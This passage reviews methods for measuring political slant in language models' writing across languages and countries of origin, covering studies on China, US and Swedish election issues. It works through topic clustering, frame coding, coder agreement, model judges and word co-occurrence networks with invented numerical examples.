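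The writing tasks came from *IssueBench*, which Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built from real conversations with chatbots. They replaced the subject of users' requests for writing help with a blank, keeping the original style and spelling. This produced 3,916 templates, such as a request for a blog post about a given issue. Lim and Röttger translated 100 of them and combined each with the 60 issues in neutral, positive and negative versions, for 36,000 prompts per model. A language model then classified each text as only for, mostly for, neutral, mostly against, only against, or a refusal. On 500 texts that people had also labelled, it scored 0.81 out of 1 on macro F1, a standard measure of accuracy.

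The table shows the share of favourable texts minus the share of critical ones, in percentage points, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen 3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

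All four models wrote more favourably about the China issues when prompted in Chinese. On the US issues, Chinese prompts made the Chinese models more critical and the American models more favourable. The paper's summary that Chinese prompts produce more criticism of the United States therefore fits only the Chinese models' totals. The American models may be more positive about everything in Chinese. The US totals are also hard to interpret because the US issues include panda diplomacy and closer ties between China and Russia, and a text that is favourable about these does not necessarily favour the United States.

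Lim and Röttger compared the two influences by calculating the Jensen–Shannon divergence between languages and between the two groups of models. On average, the divergence was slightly larger between languages (0.066) than between model groups (0.056), but which was larger varied by issue.

| Issue | Effect of model origin | Effect of language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment of Uyghurs | 0.467 | 0.172 |
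| Control over Tibet | 0.414 | 0.167 |
| US influence in Latin America | 0.096 | 0.021 |
| Chinese foreign influence campaigns | 0.104 | 0.348 |
| China's handling of COVID-19 | 0.021 | 0.229 |
| China's push for self-reliance in technology | 0.010 | 0.211 |

Lim and Röttger write that language effects dominate on China-related issues, particularly sovereignty and human rights. But their own figures show that a model's country of origin has a larger effect than language on Tibet and the Uyghurs. These two issues account for more than a third of the total origin effect across the 30 China issues. The study included two models from each country, so it can't show whether other Chinese models would write about Tibet in the same way.

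### Swedish election issues

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to the Swedish election of September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks in neutral, positive and negative versions, and sent each prompt, in Swedish, once to each of six models. This gave 148,302 responses. Most of the proposals came from online voter guides, which also record the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties.

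Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral wrote similarly about most proposals, although they come from three countries. GPT stood out for its neutrality, with mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok differed most in its positions, especially on migration, crime and gender. In the table, +2 means that every text argued only for the proposal, and −2 means that every text argued only against it.

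| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health and education staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow prison sentences for children | +1.40 | +0.63 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

The wording of the prompts explains the other five models' odd scores. The neutral version inserts the proposal into the task, for example by asking for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which encourages the model to argue for whatever is proposed. No model wrote mostly critical texts on any of the 107 proposals, even though some are left-wing and others right-wing.

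The last two rows can be treated as a rough pair of opposing statements. Reversing the sign of the second and averaging the two gives a net score of +0.02, almost neutral, for the other five models and −1.19 for Grok. The pull towards agreement therefore explains the other models' scores on gender but not Grok's. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects Grok's texts with Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views, but the study didn't test this explanation.

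All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The distance measure is also biased toward moderate parties. Voter guides code every party at 1 or 2 points from zero on each proposal, so a model that wrote only neutral texts would be closest to whichever party takes the fewest strong positions. Bruinsma and colleagues used a language model to classify the texts and had not finished checking its classifications against those of human readers.

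Grok, an American model, was the outlier, while the Chinese model DeepSeek resembled Claude and Gemini. DeepSeek's scores had an average correlation of 0.81 with those of the other models, compared with 0.63 for Grok's.

### Why the studies rank language and origin differently

*Clash of Languages* finds that language has a far larger effect than the model. Guey and colleagues, who use paired statements on disputes between the United States and China, find that language and the model's origin have about equal effects. Both results can be correct because the studies measure different things.

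The choice of issues probably matters most. Chinese and American developers have little reason to train their models differently on public transport, but they may well do so on Taiwan or Xinjiang. Using the same models and method for each issue, Lim and Röttger found that a model's origin made almost no difference to what it wrote about China's technology policy, but mattered far more than language on Tibet.

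The studies also measure slant differently. Guey and colleagues place every answer on one scale from pro-China to pro-US. Amayuelas and colleagues place each neutral text between arguments written by the same model, so their method cannot detect a slant that affects all of that model's texts equally. Here are two invented models on a fixed scale.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case for | +0.9 | +0.5 |
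| Neutral text | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Case against | −0.5 | −0.9 |

The two models' neutral texts are 0.4 apart on the fixed scale, but each lies exactly halfway between its model's two cases, so both would have the same neutral point. The method therefore hides a slant common to all of a model's texts. It hides a slant common to a whole language in the same way, and nobody has measured which kind of slant it hides more.

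A paired statement forces a model to say which side is right, so its answer will reflect the developer's decisions about sensitive disputes. Those decisions have less influence when the model writes a neutral news article on a set aspect of a topic.

The selection of models has a smaller effect. Five of Guey and colleagues' 11 models are Chinese, compared with two of the 11 in *Clash of Languages*, so the same gap between Chinese models and the rest would produce only about 60 percent as much variance in the second set. Differences in how the studies count variance between models work in the opposite direction. Guey and colleagues' 9.1 percent for origin covers only differences between groups of models, and much of their remaining variance comes from differences between models in the same group. If they had counted every model separately, as Amayuelas and colleagues did, the model's share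 would have been well above language's.

The percentages aren't comparable between the two studies. Only about 24 percent of the variance in Guey and colleagues' experiment is within cells, against 88 percent in *Clash of Languages*. Guey and colleagues' 64 repeats all used the same statement, whereas the writing prompts within a cell of *Clash of Languages* all differ. Using ten different statements about Taiwan would have increased the within-cell share and reduced all the others.

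Language effects also vary between models, so choosing different models can change the average effect. *Clash of Languages* found that language explained 5.0 percent of the variance in Gemini 3 Flash's neutral texts and 12.6 percent in Solar Pro 3's. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested eight models on Swiss popular votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 percent of the votes, but Mistral did so on only 50.0 percent. DeepSeek and Qwen, the two Chinese models, were in between at 81.2 and 83.3 percent.

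*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave models political roles to play and tested them with political-compass questions in 14 languages. Changing the language often moved their scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but a model playing a left-wing libertarian scored closer to that corner of the compass than to the right-wing authoritarian corner in every language. The paper suggests that the models use much the same political framework in each language, and that translation and differences in word use shift their scores slightly.

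## Sorting answers into topics and frames

Researchers sort texts into groups to find differences in content that a score for support or opposition doesn't capture. For example, two models could be equally neutral on Taiwan although one writes mostly about elections and the other mostly about the risk of war. Either software forms the groups from the texts themselves (topic clustering), or coders label each text from a list of frames fixed in advance.

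### How BERTopic forms topics

A common program for topic clustering is BERTopic, which Grootendorst introduced in *BERTopic* (2022). It works in four steps.

1. A language model turns each text into an embedding of several hundred numbers.
2. A program called UMAP shortens each list, often to about five numbers, while keeping neighbouring texts near each other. With hundreds of numbers per text, the nearest and farthest texts are almost equally far away, which makes groups hard to find.
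3. A program called HDBSCAN looks for places where many texts lie close together and makes each one a cluster. Texts in sparse areas stay outside every cluster, as outliers.
4. BERTopic joins all the texts in a cluster into one long document and finds the words that are distinctive of it.

The last step gives each word t a weight in each cluster c:

weight(t, c) = tf(t, c) × log(1 + A / f(t))

Here tf(t, c) is the number of times the word occurs in the cluster, f(t) is the number of times it occurs in all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose A is 10,000. If "sovereignty" occurs 80 times in one cluster and 100 times overall, its weight is 80 × ln(101), or 369. If "Taiwan" occurs 120 times in the cluster but 600 times overall, its weight is 345, so "sovereignty" ranks higher. The formula doesn't fully suppress very common words. If "the" occurs 600 times in the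 cluster and 6,000 times overall, it has a weight of 588, so researchers usually delete such words first.

A person or a model then names each topic based on its top words. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to name clusters of tweets and news articles. It gave the model each topic's keywords and some sample texts, and asked for a label of at most two words. Such a short label can cover a wide variety of texts, so it's worth reading some of them.

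Older topic models, such as latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), work from word counts alone and treat each document as a mixture of topics. BERTopic normally puts each text in a single topic, so long answers are better split into paragraphs first. In Grootendorst's tests on two news collections and Donald Trump's tweets, BERTopic's topics were more coherent than LDA's, meaning that their top words more often occurred together. A disadvantage of embeddings for research on framing is that they may place a text about "annexing" Taiwan next to one about "reunifying" it, because the two describe the same event.

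### Comparing topic shares

To compare models, researchers cluster all the texts together, so that the same topics apply to every model, and then calculate what share of each model's texts falls in each topic. Refusals and outliers need their own categories, since a model that refuses every question about sovereignty would otherwise look like one whose answers rarely discuss it.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Han and Liu used to compare survey answers, also works for topic shares. Each Kullback–Leibler divergence in its formula is:

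KL(P, M) = Σ p × log₂(p / m)

The sum runs over the topics, p is one model's share of a topic, and m is the average of the two models' shares. Here are invented shares for two models writing about Taiwan.

| Topic | Model A | Model B | Average | Term for A | Term for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-government | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.35 | −0.20 |
| Risk of war | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
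| History and law | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.16 | +0.37 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The divergence is the average of 0.19 and 0.17, or 0.18 bits out of a possible 1. *Unequal Voices* (2025) calls this measure "topic divergence" and uses it with BERTopic to compare what models write about different identity groups.

Bits are hard to picture, so it helps to also report the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports it when comparing models' answers alone with their answers in a group. Between models A and B the distance is 0.4, so 40 percent of model A's texts would have to change topic to match model B's shares.

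### Shuffling the model labels

A divergence of 0.18 bits could reflect a real difference between the models or chance variation in the texts they produced. To test this, researchers pool the texts, reassign the model labels at random and recalculate the divergence. They repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled divergence is at least as large as the original.

If each model wrote only ten texts, shuffling gives an average divergence of 0.08 bits, even though the labels now mean nothing. About 14 percent of shuffles give 0.18 or more, so the result is weak evidence of a difference. With 100 texts per model and the same shares, the average after shuffling is about 0.007 bits, and a shuffle practically never reaches 0.18. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025), which compares artists' concerns with public discussion of AI art, calculates the p-value as follows:

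p = (number of shuffles at least as large as the real value + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

If none of 10,000 shuffles reaches the real value, p is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. Adding one to both the number of shuffles that reach the real value and the total number of shuffles prevents a p-value of exactly zero, which a finite number of shuffles can't justify.

To test for a difference between two models that answered the same prompts, researchers should swap the model labels only within each prompt. For a claim about countries, they should shuffle the country labels among whole models, keeping each model's texts together. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) takes this approach to compare 12 models with 25 physicians. It shuffles the labels among the 37 decision-makers, not among their individual decisions, and finds no significant difference in how diverse the two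 groups are (p = 0.69). With only two American and two Chinese models, as in Han and Liu's study, p can't fall below one third, however many texts the models write.

Testing 50 topics separately at the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 will produce two or three false positives by chance. *Unequal Voices* therefore counts a topic as over-represented only if p is below 0.0001.

### When the clusters track something else

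Shuffling can show that two models' texts differ, but the difference may have nothing to do with politics.

Language is the most obvious alternative. In *Refining Dimensions for Improving Clustering-based Cross-lingual Topic Models*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran BERTopic with default settings on thesis abstracts that exist in both English and Chinese. One topic had the top words "cell", "protein" and "expression", and another had the same three words in Chinese. Finance also split into an English topic and a Chinese one. If a study compared American models prompted in English with Chinese models prompted in Chinese, such a split could push the divergence close to 1 even if the answers were translations of each other.

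Chang and colleagues' remedy rearranges the embeddings so that information about language collects in a few dimensions, then removes the dimension that differs most between languages. On the thesis abstracts, this raised the coherence between a topic's English and Chinese words from −0.20 to 0.18, on a scale from −1 to 1. The remedy hardly helped with an older embedding model. It is riskier for political answers than for paired abstracts because, if models write about different things in Chinese, the deleted dimension may contain part of that difference.

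Clusters can also reflect a model's writing style. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. Shuffling the words in each text barely reduced accuracy, and it stayed above 90 percent after another model had rephrased or translated the texts. Clustering software doesn't use model labels, so it won't necessarily group texts by model. But the embeddings contain information about which model wrote a text, and stripping the formatting doesn't remove it. One control is to repeat the analysis on questions about cooking or gardening. If the models diverge as much there as on Taiwan, style is the likelier explanation.

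The prompt's wording can have the opposite effect and make models look alike. Amayuelas and colleagues requested articles on democracy that focused on elections, human rights, the rule of law, civil liberties or political participation. Clustering those articles would probably return the same five topics, in nearly equal shares for every model, because the researchers chose how many articles to request on each. Clustering the articles on each topic separately would be more informative.

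Finally, the results depend on chance and on the settings. *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025) warns that BERTopic can produce different topics when rerun with the same settings. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that two runs of standard topic software often score only about 0.72 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more overlap than chance. That paper proposes a rival method, which would look better if the standard software scored low. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't make its topics better than those from another seed.

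The minimum cluster size also affects the results. *Modular versus Hierarchical* (2025), a study of mathematics papers, tested four minimum sizes between 10 and 25 and found between 1,164 and 2,953 topics. Its main findings held under all four settings, which is a good reason to trust them. The same check is useful when comparing models, because splitting topics can raise the divergence but never lower it. For example, "risk of war" in the table could split into "Chinese military pressure", which contains only model A's texts, and "American arms sales", which contains only model B's. The divergence would then rise from 0.18 to 0.48 bits, even though the texts are the same.

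### Clustering questions instead of texts

Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela (2025), in *Echoes of Power*, clustered the questions by how far two chatbots' answers diverged. In early 2025, they put 50 questions about world politics, in English, to the free web versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1. They then gave each question three kinds of score:

- the distance between the embeddings of the two answers
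- the disagreement between the answers, which the chatbots themselves rated from 1 to 5
- the divergence that each chatbot expected between the American and Chinese viewpoints, also from 1 to 5

Grouping the questions by these scores produced four clusters. In one, the answers were similar on every measure. In another, the chatbots disagreed somewhat but their answers had similar embeddings, and in a third, all the measures showed some discrepancy. The fourth contained 18 questions, most of which lacked scores because DeepSeek had refused to answer, so it reflects moderation more than framing.

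The answers differed less than the chatbots had predicted. ChatGPT had predicted strong or extreme divergence for 30 of the 50 questions, but few pairs of answers conflicted that much. For example, both chatbots rejected the label "Chinese virus" for the 2020 pandemic. Disagreement scores were highest on whether the United States is forcing a trade war with China and on who is mainly responsible for the war in Syria. On the trade war, DeepSeek's answer was closer to the American position than ChatGPT's was.

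Disagreement and embedding distance need to be measured separately because two answers can take the same stance but frame it differently. When asked about Russia's "special operation" in Ukraine, ChatGPT and DeepSeek both attributed the war to Russia, so their disagreement score was low. But their embeddings were far apart because ChatGPT cited the United Nations and NATO, while DeepSeek described China's official position and called for peace talks.

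The clusters are less useful than this example. Expected divergence is a property of the question, so two questions could be put in different clusters even if their answers were equally similar. Each chatbot also answered each question only once, so there is no way to tell how much of the distance between answers is due to chance.

### Coding with a fixed list of frames

Topic clustering shows what a text is about, but two texts on the same topic can blame different people. A codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for applying it, lets researchers look for frames directly. The best-known list comes from Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2014), in *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues*, and the rules for using it fill 44 pages in *The Policy Frames Codebook* (2020). It has 15 categories:

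- economic, and capacity and resources
- morality, and fairness and equality
- legality, and crime and punishment
- security and defence, and health and safety
- quality of life, and cultural identity
- public opinion, and political
- policy prescription and evaluation, and external regulation and reputation
- other

*The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015) applied the list to several thousand American news articles on three issues. Because the categories don't depend on the issue, researchers can compare articles on immigration with articles on smoking. The drawback is that the categories are broad, and critics argue that some of them are really topics. The two invented answers about Taiwan in the first section would probably both count as "security and defence" or "external regulation and reputation". The answers differ mostly on who is at fault and what should happen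 next, which neither label covers.

More specific frames can reveal differences that broad ones hide. Daffara and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Mendelsohn, Budak and Jurgens found that the "cultural identity" frame was only slightly more common in liberal texts about migration than in conservative ones. When they split the frame in two, they found a clear difference. Liberals presented migrants as a source of cultural diversity, while conservatives presented them as a threat to national cohesion. But frames this specific work for only one issue.

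Daffara and colleagues conclude that the list is usable outside the United States if researchers replace the American examples with local ones and draw clearer lines between overlapping frames. In their Brazilian articles, "cultural identity" never appeared, and another six of the 15 frames were each the main frame of fewer than 20 articles. The coders' backgrounds also affected how they labelled articles. When a headline mentioned adjusting student scholarships, or *bolsas*, the Brazilian coder labelled it as policy, but the Portuguese coder took *bolsas* to mean the stock exchange and labelled it as economic.

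Software trained on American articles transferred less well to Brazilian ones. The best classifier matched the human label for 67 percent of American articles but only 53 percent of Brazilian articles. GPT-4o, given the guidelines but no training examples, reached 59 percent on the Brazilian articles. That figure is generous, because an answer counted as correct if it matched either of the two coders.

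### Headlines in five Pakistani languages

Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, applied the list to text written by models. Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and DeepSeek wrote headlines for and against 11 topics, including blasphemy laws, the death penalty and the rights of religious minorities. They wrote 1,000 headlines for each side of each topic in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi, about 440,000 in all. GPT-3.5-turbo then assigned one or more of the 15 frames to each headline, and the researchers calculated a ratio for each frame:

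frame ratio = headlines with the frame / all headlines on that side of the topic

Since a headline can have several frames, the ratios can add up to more than 1. Comparing models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence requires rescaling the ratios first so that they add up to 1.

On the death penalty, Claude and Gemini relied on morality, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek preferred policy frames. The models didn't divide by country on this topic, since GPT-4 had more in common with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, than with the other American models. On religious minorities, Claude emphasised fairness, and GPT-4 combined fairness with morality and regulation.

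The paper also reports effects of language, mainly from a separate experiment in which 13 models responded to the statements of the Political Compass Test. GPT models were libertarian-left in English and more authoritarian in the Pakistani languages. However, the paper is inconsistent about the Sindhi answers, reporting in one place that they stayed libertarian-left and in another that they moved towards the authoritarian right. The main experiment had no English version, so it can't show whether the models' frames changed along with their stances.

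Its accuracy is uncertain too. Nadeem and colleagues report that human checks of a 20 percent sample supported GPT-3.5-turbo's labels, but the only sample whose size they give contained 2,200 headlines, about 0.5 percent of the total. They acknowledge that the classifier may have introduced its own biases. An American-built model applying an American list to Balochi headlines could miss any frames particular to Balochistan, and readers couldn't tell from the results.

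### How well do coders agree?

The usual way to test a codebook is to have two people label the same texts independently. The percentage of texts on which they agree is misleading, because some agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 answers uses a security frame.

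| | Coder 2: yes | Coder 2: no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coder 1: yes | 40 | 20 |
| Coder 1: no | 10 | 30 |

The two coders agree on 70 of 100 answers, so the observed agreement is 0.70. Coder 1 answers yes 60 percent of the time and coder 2 does so 50 percent of the time. If they labelled at random at those rates, they would agree on about half of the answers (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50). Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.40, which most researchers would consider too low.

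The correction is larger for rare frames. If both coders mark a frame as present in two answers and absent in 90, and each alone marks it as present in four others, they agree on 92 percent of the answers, but kappa is only 0.29. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two coders, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and ordered categories.

Coders can agree closely even when a codebook is poor. Agreement was higher for the Brazilian articles (0.78) than for the American corpus, where it never exceeded 0.70. Daffara and colleagues attribute this partly to their coders' reliance on general frames. The coders also discussed difficult cases after every round. Vague categories are easy to agree on, and two people who work together for weeks can start making the same mistakes.

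### Models as coders

Human coders are slow and expensive, so most large studies use language models to label text instead. Daffara and colleagues paid each coder 445 euros to label 300 articles, while running GPT-4o on more than 6,000 American articles with three prompts cost about 96 dollars.

*Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) compared Claude, Llama and GPT-OSS with human coders on news coverage. All three models did worse than the humans on every task. They were satisfactory at simple decisions, such as whether an article was relevant, but inadequate at identifying frames that require interpretation.

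The wording of the instructions matters too. Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi (2024), in *Decoding News Narratives*, asked GPT-4 whether headlines about gun violence were framed. With different wording, its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) for finding framed headlines fell from 65 to 47 out of 100. GPT-4 also tended to mistake emotional language for framing, which would be a serious error in a comparison between countries if one model writes more emotionally than another. Newer judges probably do better than GPT-4, but only a comparison with human labels in each language can show whether they do well enough.

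That comparison should include how much people differ among themselves. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) does this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The labels of different groups of people were 0.35 apart, and the combined labels of several models were 0.39 from the human ones. Single models, including GPT-5, were between 0.47 and 0.50 away, and randomised labels were 0.69 away. On this task, only the combined model labels were nearly as close to the human labels as those of different groups of people were to each other.

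### What a judge does with the author's nationality

A judge can also react to who supposedly wrote a text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral each write 50 statements on each of 24 controversial topics. All four models then rated how far they agreed with each of the 4,800 statements, from 0 to 100 percent, under ten attributions: no author, a person, a person from France, China or the United States, a language model, or one of the four models, whether or not it had written the text. This gave 192,000 ratings.

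When the prompt named no author, average agreement was above 90 percent for every pairing of writer and judge. When it attributed the same statements to "a person from China", all four models agreed less. DeepSeek's agreement fell the most, by 6.2 points overall.

| Judge | Change with "a person from China" |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
| Mistral | −4.5 (not significant) |
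| o3-mini | −2.6 |

DeepSeek scored one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence at 85 percent when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0 percent when it was attributed to "a person from China". The explanation it generated was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok's score for a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95 percent to 0 when the statement was attributed to "a person from the USA".

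Germani and Spitale describe the pattern as an anti-Chinese bias, but suggest that it arises because the models treat people as sharing their government's position and rate a statement lower when it doesn't fit. The healthcare example supports this explanation, and so do the ratings on the war in Gaza, where DeepSeek's agreement ratings were slightly higher for statements attributed to a Chinese person. A direct test would use statements that defend the Chinese government's position. If the explanation is right, attributing them to a Chinese person should not lower the ratings.

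The simplest precaution for studies that compare countries is to remove the name of the model, its developer and its country from every text before a judge sees it. The University of Zurich, in advice carried by the German science news service idw, recommended running ratings both with and without a source and treating any change as a warning.

A judge can still be biased when the author is hidden. On Taiwan's sovereignty, with no author named, DeepSeek agreed 92 percent with its own statements and only 56 percent with Grok's. Marking every text ten points too low wouldn't affect a comparison, but marking down one side's arguments creates a gap between the models or hides one. Coding a text's frame is a different task from agreeing with it, and a precise codebook leaves less room for the judge's own position. But Amayuelas and colleagues found that judges disagree even about whether a model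 helps both sides equally.

A study of American and Chinese models therefore needs model judges from both countries. It should report each judge's results separately and have human coders classify the texts on which the judges differ. The Chinese judge should run through an API or on the researchers' own computers. When Pacheco and colleagues used DeepSeek's website to compare pairs of answers, it refused six pairs because ChatGPT's answers set off the filter, even though DeepSeek had answered the same questions itself.

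## Co-occurrence networks of the words models use

In a co-occurrence network, the nodes are words, and a link joins two words that appear together more often than a set threshold. These networks can show differences between answers that belong to the same topic cluster or carry the same frame label. For example, if one model usually mentions Taiwan alongside "democracy" and another mentions it alongside "province", their networks will link Taiwan to different words, and a researcher can look up the sentences behind those links.

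### From answers to a network

Building the network usually takes eight steps.

1. Split each answer into sentences. Two words in one sentence usually have something to do with each other, which is less true of two words in one long answer.
2. Reduce words to their base forms, so that "elections" counts as "election" and "claimed" as "claim".
3. Delete function words, such as "the" and "of", and words that the prompt supplied, because every model repeats those. The word under study stays in even if it was in the prompt.
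4. Count how many sentences contain each word, and how many contain each pair of words.
5. Give each pair a weight that shows how strongly the two words go together.
6. Set a threshold and keep only the pairs above it. These are the links.
7. Look for communities, which are groups of words with many links inside the group and few to the rest of the network.
8. Measure centrality, which is how well connected each word is.

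Most steps involve a choice that can change the result. Standard lists of function words, for example, include "we", "they" and "not", all of which can matter in a political text.

### How strongly two words go together

Suppose that two models each write 100 sentences and that each uses "Taiwan" in 40 of them. The counts below are invented.

| | Sentences with the word | Shared with "Taiwan" | Expected by chance | Jaccard index | Mutual information |
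| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A, "democracy" | 25 | 20 | 10 | 0.44 | 1 bit |
| Model A, "province" | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 0 bits |
| Model B, "democracy" | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 0 bits |
| Model B, "province" | 20 | 16 | 8 | 0.36 | 1 bit |

The Jaccard index is the number of sentences that contain both words, divided by the number that contain at least one of them:

Jaccard = shared / (sentences with x + sentences with y − shared)

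For "Taiwan" and "democracy" in model A, this is 20 / (40 + 25 − 20), or 0.44. Pointwise mutual information instead compares the shared sentences with the number that chance would produce:

PMI = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the share of sentences that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. For the same pair, 0.20 / (0.40 × 0.25) is 2, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1. One bit therefore means the words appear together twice as often as they would by chance, and zero bits means they appear together exactly as often as they would by chance.

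Mutual information exaggerates the associations of rare words. If model A writes "typhoon" once, in a sentence that also contains "Taiwan", the pair scores 1.32 bits, more than "democracy" gets from 20 sentences. The Jaccard index understates these associations. A word that appears in only five sentences can score at most 5/40, or 0.125, with "Taiwan", even if all five sentences contain "Taiwan".

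Researchers can require a minimum number of shared sentences or divide the mutual information by −log₂ p(x, y), which gives a scale from −1 to 1. On this scale, "democracy" scores 0.43 and "typhoon" 0.20. *Narratives at Conflict* (2024) uses a normalised version to measure how strongly news frames are associated with languages in disinformation articles. The political and quality-of-life frames were prominent in Russian and least prominent in Italian and Spanish. But among the Russian-language articles, those from outlets based in Russia varied in emphasis, while those from each of the other regions had one clear focus. Language is therefore a poor substitute for country, even in texts written by people.

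### Centrality and communities

Suppose seven links in model A's sentences pass the threshold. "Taiwan", "democracy" and "election" are all linked to each other, and so are "Beijing", "military" and "strait". The seventh link joins "Taiwan" to "Beijing".

A word's degree is its number of links, so "Taiwan" has a degree of 3 and "democracy" a degree of 2. Closeness measures how few steps it takes to get from one word to all the others:

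closeness = (number of words − 1) / sum of distances to the other words

"Taiwan" is one step from three words and two steps from the other two, so its closeness is 5/7, or 0.71. For "democracy" it is 5/10, or 0.50. Another common measure, betweenness, is the share of shortest routes between other words that pass through a given word. It is 0.6 for "Taiwan", because every route between the two groups passes through it, and zero for "democracy".

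Modularity measures how cleanly a network divides into communities:

modularity = Σ [ L / m − (k / 2m)² ]

The sum runs over the communities. L is the number of links inside a community, k is the sum of its words' degrees, and m is the number of links in the whole network. Each group of three words contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or 0.18, for a total of 0.36. This total is the difference between the 86 percent of links that fall inside communities and the 50 percent expected if links were random and each word kept its degree. Community-finding software tries many groupings and keeps one with a high modularity.

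A word can be central to a network without being frequent, so a list of the most frequent words can understate its importance. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) maps official texts about AI from the United States, the European Union and China. In the EU texts, "conformity assessment", the legal term for checking that a system meets the rules, appears only 77 times but has a betweenness of 0.26, while "AI system" appears 1,207 times and has a betweenness of 0.01.

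### Comparing two networks

Suppose model B's network matches model A's, except that "province" and "reunification" replace "democracy" and "election". The networks share four of the ten links that appear in either one, an overlap of 0.40. "Taiwan" has three neighbours in each network, but only "Beijing" appears in both sets, so they share one of five distinct neighbours, an overlap of 0.20.

Every measure of the two networks' shape is identical. "Taiwan" has the same degree, closeness and betweenness in both, and both have a modularity of 0.36. A comparison based only on these measures would show no difference between the models, although one connects "Taiwan" with elections and the other with reunification. For research on framing, a word's neighbours are usually more informative than its centrality scores.

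The threshold can also create or remove a difference. The table applies three thresholds to the Jaccard scores in the first example.

| Threshold | Model A links "Taiwan" to | Model B links "Taiwan" to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | democracy, province | democracy, province |
| 0.20 | democracy | province |
| 0.40 | democracy | neither |

At the lowest threshold the models look the same, at the middle one they look opposed, and at the highest, model B appears to associate no particular words with Taiwan's status. No rule identifies the right threshold, so researchers should report results at several, or compare the edge weights directly and use a threshold only to draw the network.

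An overlap of 40 percent also needs a baseline, which a split-half test can supply. If networks built from two random halves of model A's answers share only 45 percent of their links, a 40 percent overlap with model B is little evidence that the models differ. All the networks must be built from the same amount of text, because smaller samples miss more links.

### Resampling whole answers

Researchers can resample the answers to find out how precise a difference is. Suppose each model's 100 sentences come from 20 answers of five sentences each.

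1. Draw 20 answers at random from model A's 20, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some answers appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Do the same for model B.
3. Recalculate both networks and the difference between them, such as the gap in the Jaccard index for "Taiwan" and "democracy".
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95 percent of the differences is the confidence interval.

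Resampling single sentences would make the result look too precise, because an answer that mentions democracy once is likely to mention it again. The gap in the example is 0.40, and its interval would run from about 0.24 to 0.56 if all 100 sentences were independent. If similarity between sentences from the same answer tripled the variance, the interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.67. When several answers come from the same prompt, researchers should resample whole prompts, keeping both models' answers to each prompt together. The label-shuffling test for topic shares also works here, under the same condition.

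It is also safer to choose the target words before looking at the network. A network of 100 words has 4,950 possible links, so testing them all would produce about 250 false positives.

### Links from grammar

Words can share a sentence without being connected in meaning, so an alternative is to link only words that are grammatically related. In "Taiwan held free elections while prices rose", a grammatical network links "free" to "election" but not "Taiwan" to "price".

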